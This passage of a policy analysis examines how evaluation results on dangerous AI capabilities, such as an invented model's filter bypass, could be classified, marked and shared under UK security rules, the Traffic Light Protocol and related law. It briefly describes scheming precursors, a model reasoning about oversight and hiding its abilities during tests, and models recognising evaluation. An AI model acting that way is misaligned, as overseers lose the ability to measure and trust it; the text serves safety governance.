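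These audiences resemble the Forum's tiers, but the defaults differ, which matters when a result contains something that neither body foresaw. An evaluator following the Forum would withhold it until someone showed that it was safe to share, while one following the Canadian advice would share it unless there was a reason not to. The Canadian default seems better for scores and limitations, which are of little use to attackers. The Forum's default seems better for working jailbreaks, because nobody can recall a jailbreak after publication.

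The Network (NAAIMES) adds little on this question. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains how to run and record a test but not who may see which part of the result. It advises evaluators to keep complete logs, report uncertainty, record whether safeguards were on or off, report any sign that the model recognised it was under test, and document the methods and effects of any jailbreaks they tried. Following this advice makes the result more reliable, but it also makes the evaluator's files more dangerous.

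The document also excludes red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, so it omits much of what a dangerous-capability evaluation involves. Every page is marked OFFICIAL, even though the Network has published the document. FOR PUBLIC RELEASE would have been clearer, but the Cabinet Office lets each organisation decide whether to use that instruction.

### Matching the reporting tiers to the UK tests

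The Forum's public tier closely matches OFFICIAL - FOR PUBLIC RELEASE, and its trusted tier mostly matches OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE also covers damage to an organisation's own work, so AISI could use it for test questions that are harmless but would become useless once developers trained on them.

The private tier has no single UK equivalent, because the Forum sorts information by audience, while the Cabinet Office sorts it by the damage a leak could do and the likely attackers. A developer's training data and a working jailbreak both belong in the private tier. Leaked training data might only help a competitor, which would justify OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE with the COMMERCIAL descriptor, but a leaked jailbreak might help someone attack a power station, which could justify SECRET.

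A larger mismatch is that most of the Cabinet Office's damage tests refer to the UK, its allies or friendly nations. The tests for danger to life do not mention nationality, so a finding that could help someone spread a disease counts wherever the victims live. But criminals could use a leaked jailbreak to shut down the payment system of a country with which Britain has poor relations, without killing anyone or affecting the British economy. The evaluator could still justify marking the finding SECRET by arguing that a leak from a British institute would seriously damage the UK's reputation, but that argument ignores the victims' losses. The UK tests therefore fit biological findings, where the main danger is to life, better than cyber findings.

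Even the tests for danger to life are awkward to apply. SECRET requires a direct threat to life, but a leaked jailbreak harms nobody until someone obtains the model, gets past any remaining defences and carries out an attack. TOP SECRET has a looser test, but it covers only information that bears directly on national security. An evaluator could reasonably ask what an attacker would still need after reading the document, with a shorter list making a stronger case for SECRET.

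The UK tiers also depend on who would try to steal the information, and those people may not be the ones who would misuse it. A teenager who could do serious harm with a jailbreak probably can't break into AISI, but an activist or a disgruntled employee might obtain it and post it online, where the teenager could find it. A state that stole the jailbreak might keep it to itself, so the leak could cause more harm than the state's theft. Leakers and activists are typical threats at OFFICIAL, while SECRET assumes capable states. The evaluator would then have to decide how to weigh the potential damage, which suggests SECRET, against the likely thief, which suggests OFFICIAL.

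### A worked example

Suppose AISI tests an invented model called Larkspur, which its developer has announced but not released. The test has 40 tasks: 36 short exercises and four complete attacks on simulated networks with working defences. The developer turns off its safety filters for the test.

Larkspur solves 14 tasks, or 35%, but none of the four complete attacks. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 50% by the standard Wilson formula, which also reproduces the Canadian figures. AISI then tests the filters on the version customers will use and finds one serious weakness, a type of request they fail to block. It confirms this bypass by repeating six of the tasks with the filters on.

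| Part | Marking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: Larkspur failed to take over a defended network unaided | OFFICIAL - FOR PUBLIC RELEASE | Buyers and ministers can use it, and attackers gain almost nothing |
| Scores: 14 of 40, the interval and results by type of task | OFFICIAL - FOR PUBLIC RELEASE | Outsiders need figures to check a claim that the model lacks a capability |
| Method: attempts and computing power allowed, scoring rules and limitations | OFFICIAL - FOR PUBLIC RELEASE | Readers can judge whether the model had a fair chance |
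| Elicitation: the scaffold and prompts that raised the score from 9 to 14 | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - AISI AND NCSC USE ONLY | The techniques would help an attacker a little with Larkspur and perhaps more with a later model |
| Test items: the 40 tasks and their answers | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - AISI USE ONLY | Developers could train on them, which would damage AISI's work |
| Transcripts: full records of every attempt | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - RECIPIENTS ONLY - COMMERCIAL | They reproduce the tasks and the model's reasoning, and six contain the bypass |
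| Weakness: the request that gets past the filters | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - RECIPIENTS ONLY - COMMERCIAL | A leak would embarrass the developer and let people misuse a model of limited ability |

AISI would clear the first three parts for publication before adding FOR PUBLIC RELEASE. It could also publish one harmless sample task, as the Forum recommends. The bypass is a serious flaw, but it stays at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE because Larkspur can do little of what the filters are supposed to prevent. If the bypass also unlocked dangerous help with biology, AISI would have to reassess it.

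### When "cannot" becomes "can"

Now suppose Larkspur solves 31 of the 40 tasks (78%, with an interval of about 62% to 88%) and completes three of the four full attacks. AISI finds the same bypass as before, but anyone who uses it now gets a model that can take over a defended network.

| Part | New marking | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - EMBARGOED, then OFFICIAL - FOR PUBLIC RELEASE | The public still needs it, but the developer should close the bypass first |
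| Scores | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE for the breakdown by task; the total follows the headline | The breakdown tells attackers which jobs to give the model |
| Method | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, with a short summary that follows the headline | The computing power needed for success tells a criminal what an attack would cost |
| Elicitation | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - RECIPIENTS ONLY | The techniques now raise the score from 19 to 31, though an attacker would also have to get past the filters |
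| Test items | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - AISI USE ONLY | Nothing, because AISI was protecting the tests rather than hiding the answer |
| Transcripts | SECRET - RECIPIENTS ONLY - COMMERCIAL for the six with the bypass; the rest keep their marking | Anyone holding one of the six also holds the weakness |
| Weakness | SECRET - RECIPIENTS ONLY - COMMERCIAL | A leak before the repair could seriously damage critical infrastructure, and capable states would want it |

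Only the weakness and the six transcripts that contain it move to SECRET. Most of the other changes use handling instructions within OFFICIAL, so AISI's staff can keep working on those parts with their normal computers and vetting.

Moving the weakness to SECRET could make it harder to repair, because the engineers who must do the work may lack clearance and a secure network. And if AISI reached Larkspur through the developer's servers, the company's ordinary logs may already contain the bypass, and marking AISI's copy would not protect them.

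OpenAI has published a "can" headline. In September 2026 it announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. These restrictions allowed the company to be open about the finding.

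A "can" result also does not always require keeping the details secret. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found with a Claude model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, and Anthropic explained both. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found flaws in cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld the methods. The models found new weaknesses both times, but only the December flaws affected systems in use. An evaluator should therefore treat a "can" result as a reason to review every part, and raise the level of only those parts that would help someone cause harm.

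### Harmless parts that become sensitive together

An evaluator can mark all seven parts sensibly and still reveal too much, because readers can combine them. The Cabinet Office says combining data creates new information through volume and through links.

A single Larkspur transcript shows one attempt at one task, but all 40 together may show which defences the model reliably defeats and which always stop it. That information would help a defender, but also an attacker choosing a target.

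Links between separate statements can be more dangerous because they need so little material. Suppose AISI publishes the headline result that Larkspur can take over a defended network, and a week later the developer tells customers that it will update the safety filters on 14 March. Neither statement contains a secret, but together they suggest that a powerful model has a hole in its filters and that anyone who wants to exploit the hole has until 14 March. This is also why the Forum would let trusted networks know of a flaw only if the notice names neither the model nor the method.

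AISI can reduce this risk in its own files by storing the parts separately and checking each proposed release against what is already public. It has less control over what others release, because the developer writes its own system card and another institute may publish tests of the same model. AISI would need to keep a running list of what they have disclosed, and ask the developer about upcoming announcements before clearing a headline for release.

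### Markings that reveal the answer

If evaluators restrict results only when a model proves dangerous, the restriction reveals the finding. Someone who never opens the Larkspur files could learn the finding from a register that lists "Larkspur: filter weakness" as SECRET.

The Cabinet Office's rules prevent some of these clues. Staff must not write the classification on the outside of an envelope containing OFFICIAL or SECRET material. But when they email OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information, they put the handling instruction in the subject line or use an electronic label. If AISI's elicitation notes normally arrive marked AISI AND NCSC USE ONLY and one set arrives marked RECIPIENTS ONLY, a colleague who notices the change can guess the reason.

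Withholding a result can reveal as much as publishing it. If AISI published every "cannot" result within a month and delayed every "can" result, companies and journalists would soon learn that a delay meant "can". Vague announcements also encourage guessing. When the NSA warned of new cryptographic discoveries in December 2026 without describing them, it was unclear whether the warning referred to research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Martin reported that the NCSC had to explain the next day that the two were separate.

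One solution is for AISI to start all seven parts at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - RECIPIENTS ONLY, whatever the score, and review them on a fixed date. Starting at SECRET would hide more, but it would force routine tests onto secure systems. A neutral title, such as a serial number, would hide the subject of any part later given a higher marking.

AISI could also agree the markings for each outcome before the test. NAAIMES already considers it best practice to review and approve the planned experiments and draft reports before evaluators start setting up the model. Adding two columns of markings to the draft report, one for "cannot" and one for "can", would take little extra work and make it harder to choose a marking because the result was embarrassing. The fixed date would have to apply to both outcomes, and if the result was "can", AISI might need to publish a risk level while the repair was still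 under way.

### When two people choose different markings

Two careful analysts can assign different levels to the same finding. One might mark the Larkspur bypass SECRET because it could help someone attack a power company. The other might choose OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE because the developer expects to fix it within ten days and competent hackers could probably find it themselves. They agree on the facts but disagree about how likely the harm is and how much the document would contribute to it.

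American agencies had a similar problem when they publicly described the danger from the cryptography flaws, though they were not choosing a classification. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the same discoveries a serious danger to the encryption that protects sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be true, since a threat may be serious for some systems without being immediate for most people. But readers could not easily tell whether both were true, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

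Within one organisation, the Cabinet Office's rules can settle the dispute. The originator decides, with advice from its security team if necessary, and others may challenge the marking with a reasoned argument. A list of typical evaluation findings and their usual levels, like the one the nuclear regulator gives its industry, would prevent many of these disputes. For the bypass, the list could include questions about what the model can do once the filters fail, whether the developer has repaired them and how easily someone else could find the same flaw.

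The rules help less when two organisations discover the same thing independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptography flaws. If AISI and the developer each found the Larkspur bypass, each would control its own report. AISI could mark its report SECRET while the developer described the bypass in an ordinary company email, and an attacker who obtained the email would not need AISI's report.

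## Naming the recipients: handling instructions, descriptors and sharing between companies

After AISI chooses a level for each part of a result, it must choose the recipients. Under *Working at OFFICIAL*, the UK government's guidance for the lowest tier, the originator decides whether each recipient needs to know. The originator must also be confident that the recipient understands the necessary security controls and has them in place. But officials get no method for judging a claimed need, and they could easily mistake working on AI policy for a need to know.

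### From a decision to a name

It is more useful to ask what each person will decide with the information. AISI can then give each person only the detail that decision requires, and leave out anyone who has no decision to make. In the second version of the Larkspur example, the invented model can take over a defended network, and AISI has found a request that gets past the model's filters.

| Recipient | Decision | Least detail needed |
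|---|---|---|
| Two engineers who maintain Larkspur's filters | How to close the bypass | The exact request, the version tested and the six transcripts that contain it |
| The developer's head of releases | Whether to delay the launch | What the bypass unlocks and how long the repair should take |
| A minister | Whether to ask the developer to wait | The headline finding and a risk level |
| An analyst at the NCSC | Whether to warn operators of critical systems | The kinds of network Larkspur took over |
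| The safeguards lead at a rival developer | Whether to check their own filters | The general type of request, without Larkspur's name |
| The security manager of a power company | Which defences to strengthen first | What to change and by when |

Only the filter engineers need the working bypass. The minister's decision may matter more than theirs, but the minister needs only two sentences to make it. The power company is the most awkward case, because advice on what to change can reveal what is broken. AISI could hide the important change by recommending several at once, but the company would have to pay for all of them.

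*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar process for the US government. "Finders", such as developers and outside researchers, would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", which might be government agencies, AI companies or DNA synthesis firms. The coordinator would collect only what it needed to sort the reports: the developer and model, the sensitivity of the information, the tests and their results, planned countermeasures and the computing power used in training. Some of this, such as the testers' names, would stay with the coordinator or the agency leading the response.

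O'Brien and colleagues would leave the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques out of the reports, because thieves could use them to build a competing system. This makes sense for a first report, but fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) is also used to draw out a model's full ability, so a government laboratory trying to reproduce the result may need the omitted details. The finder could put them in a second document for the people who will repeat the test.

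### What the existing markings can do

RECIPIENTS ONLY suits the bypass because it ties a document to named people. Under its rules, senders should avoid blind copies and may use a shared inbox only if they know who has access to it. AISI will rarely know this about a developer's general security address, so it could use the address to ask for a named contact and then send the bypass to that person alone.

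Named lists go out of date. If the only engineer on the list is on holiday when an attack begins, someone at the company has to reach AISI for permission to tell a colleague. AISI could name a deputy for each recipient and provide a number to call at night.

[ORGANISATION] USE ONLY works well for material that a whole team uses and outsiders don't need, such as AISI's test items. It is less suitable for a large developer, because it gives the person who sells the model the same access as the engineer who maintains the filters. HMG USE ONLY is wrong for most of a result, because it would let every department see the bypass but keep it from the developer, which has to fix it.

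The descriptors are less helpful. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, thought AISI most likely treated information from developers as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE with the COMMERCIAL descriptor. MARKET SENSITIVE would have suited the encryption flaws of December 2026. But both descriptors concern harm to business, and neither warns readers that someone could use the document to attack a hospital.

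This can matter if, for example, the developer withdraws Larkspur from sale and no longer minds who knows about its filters. An official might conclude that the document can circulate more widely because the reason for COMMERCIAL has gone, even though the same request still works on other models.

### A descriptor for misuse

The central list has no descriptor for information that could help someone cause harm. AISI could create its own descriptors, such as BIO and CYBER, for dangerous capabilities in those fields.

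A new descriptor is worth having only if it requires people to do something. BIO could require a biosecurity specialist to approve each new recipient. CYBER could require the originator to contact whoever maintains the affected software, and to review the marking once a fix is available. Separating the two makes some sense because a software flaw usually becomes less dangerous after people install the fix, while instructions for making a pathogen more infectious may remain dangerous for decades.

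When an organisation adds controls beyond the Cabinet Office's minimum, other organisations have to meet only the minimum unless the sender tells them otherwise. A developer's engineer who received a document marked BIO would therefore have no reason to follow AISI's extra controls unless AISI explained them. AISI could print the explanation on the first page, but the descriptor would then add little for that reader. A descriptor on the central list would work better within government, where staff could learn it in training, but companies and foreign institutes would still need the explanation.

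A descriptor could also show a thief which messages are worth stealing. Under the guidance, staff should put the descriptor for RECIPIENTS ONLY emails in the subject line or an electronic label. A thief who has copied a mailbox of 50,000 messages could then search for BIO. A codeword such as HERON would reveal that a message was important, but not what it was about.

A subject label does, however, help people send a finding to the right place. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the coordinator's staff to check whether each report concerned biology, cyberattacks or something else, so that the right agency received it. AISI could record the subject in a restricted register and mark the document with a single broader descriptor, such as MISUSE, followed by a sentence on how to handle it. The broader descriptor would correct the impression that only a company's profits are at stake, and would help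 a thief less than BIO would.

### What a longer list costs

Every extra recipient is another person who could leak the information, deliberately or by accident. Suppose each has the same small chance, *p*, of doing so before the secret expires. One person keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*. If recipients act independently, all *n* of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is:

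1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001, or one in a thousand, the chance grows quickly:

| People on the list | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The value of *p* is only an illustration, and the independence assumption is doubtful. If all 200 recipients read the document on one server, a single break-in exposes everyone's copy, and cutting the list to 20 does little to prevent it. People may also take less care with a document that hundreds of others have, because nobody could easily trace a leak to them. If this doubled *p* to 0.002, the chance of a leak with 200 recipients would rise from 18% to 33%. Some recipients are also less careful than others. Adding one person with a 5% chance of leaking is about as risky as adding 51 people with a 0.1% chance each.

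The formula also leaves out the benefit of warning people. Suppose there is a 40% chance that attackers will find a flaw by themselves before anyone repairs it, and that a warning halves the damage operators suffer. If AISI tells nobody, the expected damage is 40% of what a successful attack on unwarned operators would do. If warning all the operators means telling 200 people, the chance that attackers learn of the flaw rises to 51%, but the expected damage falls to about 25%. If it means telling 1,000 people, the chance rises to 78% and the expected damage is 39%, almost the same as if AISI told nobody.

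These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If attackers have only a 5% chance of finding the flaw on their own, warning 200 people makes matters worse. So before adding recipients, AISI should estimate both how trustworthy they are and how soon someone else will find the same thing.

The formula also implies that an originator gains most from being strict while a list is short. The 21st person added raises the chance of a leak by about 0.1 percentage points, but the 1,001st raises it by less than 0.04, because by then the secret has probably leaked already.

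### Sharing between rival developers

Some of the people who could use a warning about a jailbreak work for the developer's competitors. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share such information. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) names the six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

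The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses, such as jailbreaks or attempts to corrupt training data. The second is threats, meaning people who try to steal or tamper with models, and the methods these people use. The third is "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Dangerous-capability results fall within this third kind.

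Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, including designing evaluations, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that learns of a rival's jailbreak could test its own model for the same fault, but could not use the jailbreak to win the rival's customers. The standard UK markings limit who may hold a document, but not what the holder may do with it. AISI could add a similar limit on use fairly easily, because the Cabinet Office allows originators to write additional instructions beneath a marking. For the Larkspur bypass, the instruction "Use only to test and repair safeguards" would be enough.

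The Forum reports that its first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies. It gives no figures or examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies exchange their most serious findings or only the less embarrassing ones. Although every company benefits from receiving warnings, sending them is risky, and the Forum acknowledges that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

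For the same reason, the Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. If telling a competitor about a flaw created a duty to tell a regulator, companies might not tell anyone. The concern is reasonable, but the separation also suits companies that would rather not report to regulators at all.

Competition law also limits what companies can share with each other. A message about a new model's abilities may also reveal when it will go on sale or what it cost to build, and competitors could use this to coordinate their plans. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, argues that giving commercially sensitive information to governments or the public should not raise competition concerns, whereas private exchanges between rivals may. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing only what is necessary, or by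 sharing through a third party or a government process.

US authorities addressed a similar worry in 2014, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cyber-threat information would not normally raise antitrust issues. O'Brien and colleagues suggested a limited safe harbour for AI companies too, warning that the 2014 assurance might not cover them because AI capabilities may be more commercially sensitive than ordinary cyber threats. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 for a narrow antitrust exemption covering AI companies that share threat information. Because the Forum treats threats and capabilities as separate categories, an exemption for "threat information" might protect a warning about hackers but not a capability test score.

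Much of the American argument in autumn 2026 was about a different kind of cooperation. In September, OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). On 18 September, a plaintiff sued those companies and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development, according to Hetzscholdt's 2026 post on the Buist lawsuit. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already allow companies to agree to slow or coordinate their releases.

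Unlike an agreement to delay products, telling a competitor how to block a jailbreak does not restrict what customers can buy, provided that the message leaves out prices and release dates. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, although the routes offer different degrees of protection. The case for a new antitrust exemption therefore seems weaker for sharing evaluation results than for pausing development. Official guidance might be enough to reassure company lawyers.

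The choice of intermediary also matters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerages regulate themselves. A body run by three competitors would not be a very independent intermediary. AISI, which sells no models, could tell each developer about faults in that developer's filters without revealing whose model first exposed them.

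### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cyber-incident teams have a simpler way to control onward sharing, the Traffic Light Protocol. According to SecurityWeek, a British government body, the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, established it in 1999. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, now maintains it and launched version 2.0 in August 2022. The definitions in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* correspond only partly to the UK markings.

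| Label | Who may have the information | Closest standard UK marking |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | RECIPIENTS ONLY |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | [ORGANISATION] USE ONLY |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | None |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | None |
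| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | FOR PUBLIC RELEASE |

The sender chooses a label and must make sure recipients understand it. Anyone who wants to share the information more widely must ask the sender. The protocol requires no damage test, vetting or special computer network, and FIRST states that it is not a formal classification scheme.

TLP:AMBER would be particularly useful for evaluation results. If AISI warns a security company that AI models can defeat a certain defence, the company may need to pass the warning to the hospitals it protects. With a USE ONLY marking, the company would have to ask AISI first, or AISI would have to list every hospital in advance. TLP:AMBER would let the company pass on the warning without asking, but only to clients who need it to protect themselves.

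TLP:GREEN needs more care because, if the sender does not define the community, recipients should assume it means people working in cybersecurity or cyber defence. That default would suit a warning about hacking, but it could spread a biological finding among thousands of people with no use for it. AISI would have to name the community, for example biosecurity staff at companies that sell synthetic DNA.

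The protocol also does nothing to keep a document secure, so a TLP:RED message may sit in an ordinary inbox on a badly protected laptop. The protocol therefore can't replace SECRET for a bypass that would let criminals take over defended networks, though it could work alongside the UK markings for less dangerous material. AISI might adopt TLP:AMBER as a local handling instruction and label a short warning OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - TLP:AMBER. British officials would recognise OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, and company security teams would recognise TLP:AMBER.

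### How early to tell a government

A recipient list is of little use if the recipients get the finding after the model is on sale. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, details they cannot publish. The companies did not specify which details they would share or when, and researchers have proposed several answers.

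Under Belfield's proposal, companies would start sharing information before they train a model. He lists eight kinds of information they could share, including the expected training dates, computing power and capabilities, and who will test the model and for how long. Companies could publish some of it and give the rest only to governments. For example, a company might announce that its security is adequate but tell only the government which protective measures it uses. Belfield argues that this would take little extra work, because companies need most of the information for their own planning. Sharing it early would also let an institute such as AISI object to a one-week test while there was still time to arrange a longer one.

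Pistillo and Stix propose that developers report the first signs of danger during internal tests. They call these signs "precursory capabilities", meaning simpler skills that a model needs before it can do the harmful thing. These skills can build on one another, and Pistillo and Stix arrange them in zones leading to a "red line", a level of risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. For scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend, an early sign is that the model can reason about whether anyone oversees it, and a much later one is that it can hide its abilities during a test.

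Pistillo and Stix want AI institutes to receive these reports and to protect them more strictly in each successive zone, if necessary by classifying them. The zones would give developers and institutes a shared vocabulary, but they are a poor guide to how a document should be marked. A zone describes how close the model is to danger, while the marking should depend on how much a reader could do with the document. A criminal might gain nothing from a one-sentence finding from the last zone but could immediately use a working jailbreak from an earlier one. AISI could use the zones to decide when to start a recipient list and still mark each part of a report separately.

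O'Brien and colleagues focus on what happens after someone finds a dangerous capability. They propose that Congress require reporting and fund a coordinator with about 15 staff and $8 million a year, enough to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Separate working groups would respond to biological, cyber and other risks. In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure, and warns the government. Agencies then use the model to find and fix the weaknesses before an adversary has a comparable one.

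Some arrangements now resemble parts of these proposals, though the papers may not have inspired them. The TRAINS taskforce brings CAISI together with security agencies, much as a working group would. When Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption flaws, they told the US government before the public, giving the government time to prepare. They did this under voluntary arrangements rather than the compulsory system that O'Brien and colleagues wanted. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement includes dangerous capabilities on a shared list of topics, but it has no zones, and the list omits training dates and computing power. As of May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how its members might share this information with governments.

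## Binding companies and governments to the same rules

An engineer who opens an AISI report marked RECIPIENTS ONLY knows how AISI wants it handled, but whether they have to comply depends on who employs them, what they have signed and which country they are in.

### Inside government

AISI's staff are civil servants, so their employer can enforce a marking directly. They must report any suspected leak to their security team. The Cabinet Office warns that people responsible for a leak may face disciplinary proceedings and lose their clearance, which could end the career of someone who tests dangerous models. In serious cases they may also face prosecution.

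The main criminal law on leaks is the *Official Secrets Act 1989*. It applies to "Crown servants", who include ministers and civil servants, and to "government contractors". The maximum sentence for an unauthorised disclosure is two years in prison. The Act doesn't mention the three tiers, so prosecutors can't rely on a SECRET stamp. They must show that the information belonged to one of four categories and that disclosing it had, or was likely to have, a particular effect.

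| Category | Effect of the disclosure | A result that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Security or intelligence | Damage to the work of the intelligence services | A test built with secret intelligence |
| Defence | Harm to the armed forces, to British interests abroad or to British citizens abroad | A model's success against military equipment |
| International relations | Harm to British interests abroad or to British citizens abroad | A confidential finding from another government |
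| Crime | An offence, or an obstacle to preventing or detecting one | A working jailbreak |

The Larkspur bypass, the request that gets past the invented model's filters, seems to fit best under the Act's crime category. Prosecutors would have to prove only that the disclosure led to an offence or was likely to, not that it damaged the state. Most headline findings and scores fit none of the Act's categories. An official who leaked an embarrassing score could therefore lose their job without committing a crime under the Act, even if the score was marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

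The marking still matters in court. Accused officials have a defence if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the information was of the protected kind or that disclosing it would do the relevant damage. A SECRET marking makes that defence much harder to argue.

Members of the intelligence services may not disclose anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. A minister can use a written notice to extend this rule to other people whose work is connected with those services, for renewable periods of five years. AISI staff who use secret intelligence to build tests could receive such a notice, though it would not cover an ordinary jailbreak. The National Security Act 2023 separately covers people who obtain or disclose protected information for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

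### Contracts and clearances for companies

The government usually binds companies by contract. The UK government's *Contractors and Contracting Authorities* (2024) requires contractors to pass their GSCP duties on to any subcontractors. Departments must tell contractors about any marking not on the central list, so AISI would have to tell them before using a new descriptor such as MISUSE.

Defence has the most developed version of this system. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026), a supplier's security duties take legal effect only when the ministry notifies the supplier of them in writing. For work at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above, the ministry sends a Security Aspects Letter, which lists each sensitive aspect of the work and its classification. The supplier signs an acknowledgement before starting, and the ministry reviews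 the letter at least once a year. The ministry gives the example of a radio transmitter that needs no classification itself but operates at a SECRET frequency. During manufacture, the supplier must protect only the components that reveal the frequency.

AISI could write a similar letter for an evaluation, listing the seven parts of a result and the marking each would receive if the model failed or succeeded. The ministry wants these letters kept at the lowest classification possible so that the people who need them can read them. Listing an item as SECRET does not make the letter SECRET unless the item's existence is secret. A letter written before the test would avoid that problem, because nobody would yet know whether there was a weakness to hide.

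The ministry's standard conditions for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material include locked storage, basic recruitment checks and, normally, encrypted email. Suppliers may use the material only for the contract, and their duties continue after the contract ends. A contract can therefore restrict what a company does with a jailbreak. A supplier may query a classification, and the department must respond promptly.

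A company that wants to keep SECRET material on its own premises needs a further approval called a facility security clearance. The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) sets the conditions for defence work. A company can't apply without a sponsor, such as a government department. It must be on the British company register, and at least half of its board, or of its UK management board, must be British nationals living in the UK. A vetted board member is responsible for security, and a vetted controller manages it day to day. Accreditation is free, but the company pays for any changes to its buildings and systems.

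An American developer might meet these conditions through a British subsidiary. But each clearance covers a particular site, so one for a London office would not help engineers who maintain the filters in San Francisco. Companies may not publicise their clearances, because this could attract spies. Outsiders therefore can't tell which developers, if any, could store a SECRET result.

### A British marking in San Francisco

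Suppose AISI emails a report marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - RECIPIENTS ONLY to an American engineer in San Francisco whose company has signed nothing. The marking alone creates no legal duty for the engineer or the company, because the GSCP is a British administrative policy.

Someone outside government can commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act by disclosing protected information that an official entrusted to them in confidence. But the Act covers conduct abroad mainly by British citizens and Crown servants. If the American engineer and a British colleague both posted the Larkspur bypass from the San Francisco office, the Act could apply to the British colleague but probably not to the American. The Act's separate duty to take reasonable care of entrusted documents does not apply to either of them there.

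It is also unclear whether a developer that gives AISI access to a model becomes a government contractor under the Act. The definition covers people who provide goods or services for a minister's purposes and does not mention payment, so prosecutors could argue that free access to a model counts. A developer would probably prefer to settle this before the test.

English courts can protect confidential information without a contract if the recipient knew, or should have known, that it was confidential. But AISI would have to sue, perhaps after the leak and perhaps in California. A short non-disclosure agreement would be more reliable. It could state who may read the report, what they may use it for, when they must return it and which courts would hear a dispute.

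Without an agreement, AISI's main sanction is to stop sending findings. That is a weak threat against a company that can stop sending models.

### Results that a developer gives to AISI

Internal test results that a developer gives AISI become subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000 as well as the GSCP, because AISI is part of a government department. Anyone in the world may ask for them, and the department normally has 20 working days to respond.

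A classification alone does not justify refusing to release information, so officials need an exemption under the Act. Several exemptions could apply to an evaluation. Most require a public interest test, under which the department must release the information unless the case for withholding it is stronger.

| Exemption | A result it might protect | Public interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| Future publication (section 22) | Scores that AISI already plans to publish | Yes |
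| Security bodies (section 23) | Information from GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC | No |
| National security (section 24) | A flaw in software that runs the electricity grid | Yes |
| International relations (section 27) | A confidential finding from CAISI | Yes |
| Law enforcement (section 31) | A jailbreak that would help criminals | Yes |
| Health and safety (section 38) | A biological method that could endanger people | Yes |
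| Information provided in confidence (section 41) | A developer's internal test report | No, but courts consider the public interest when deciding whether a breach of confidence is actionable |
| Commercial interests (section 43) | The design of a developer's safety filters | Yes |

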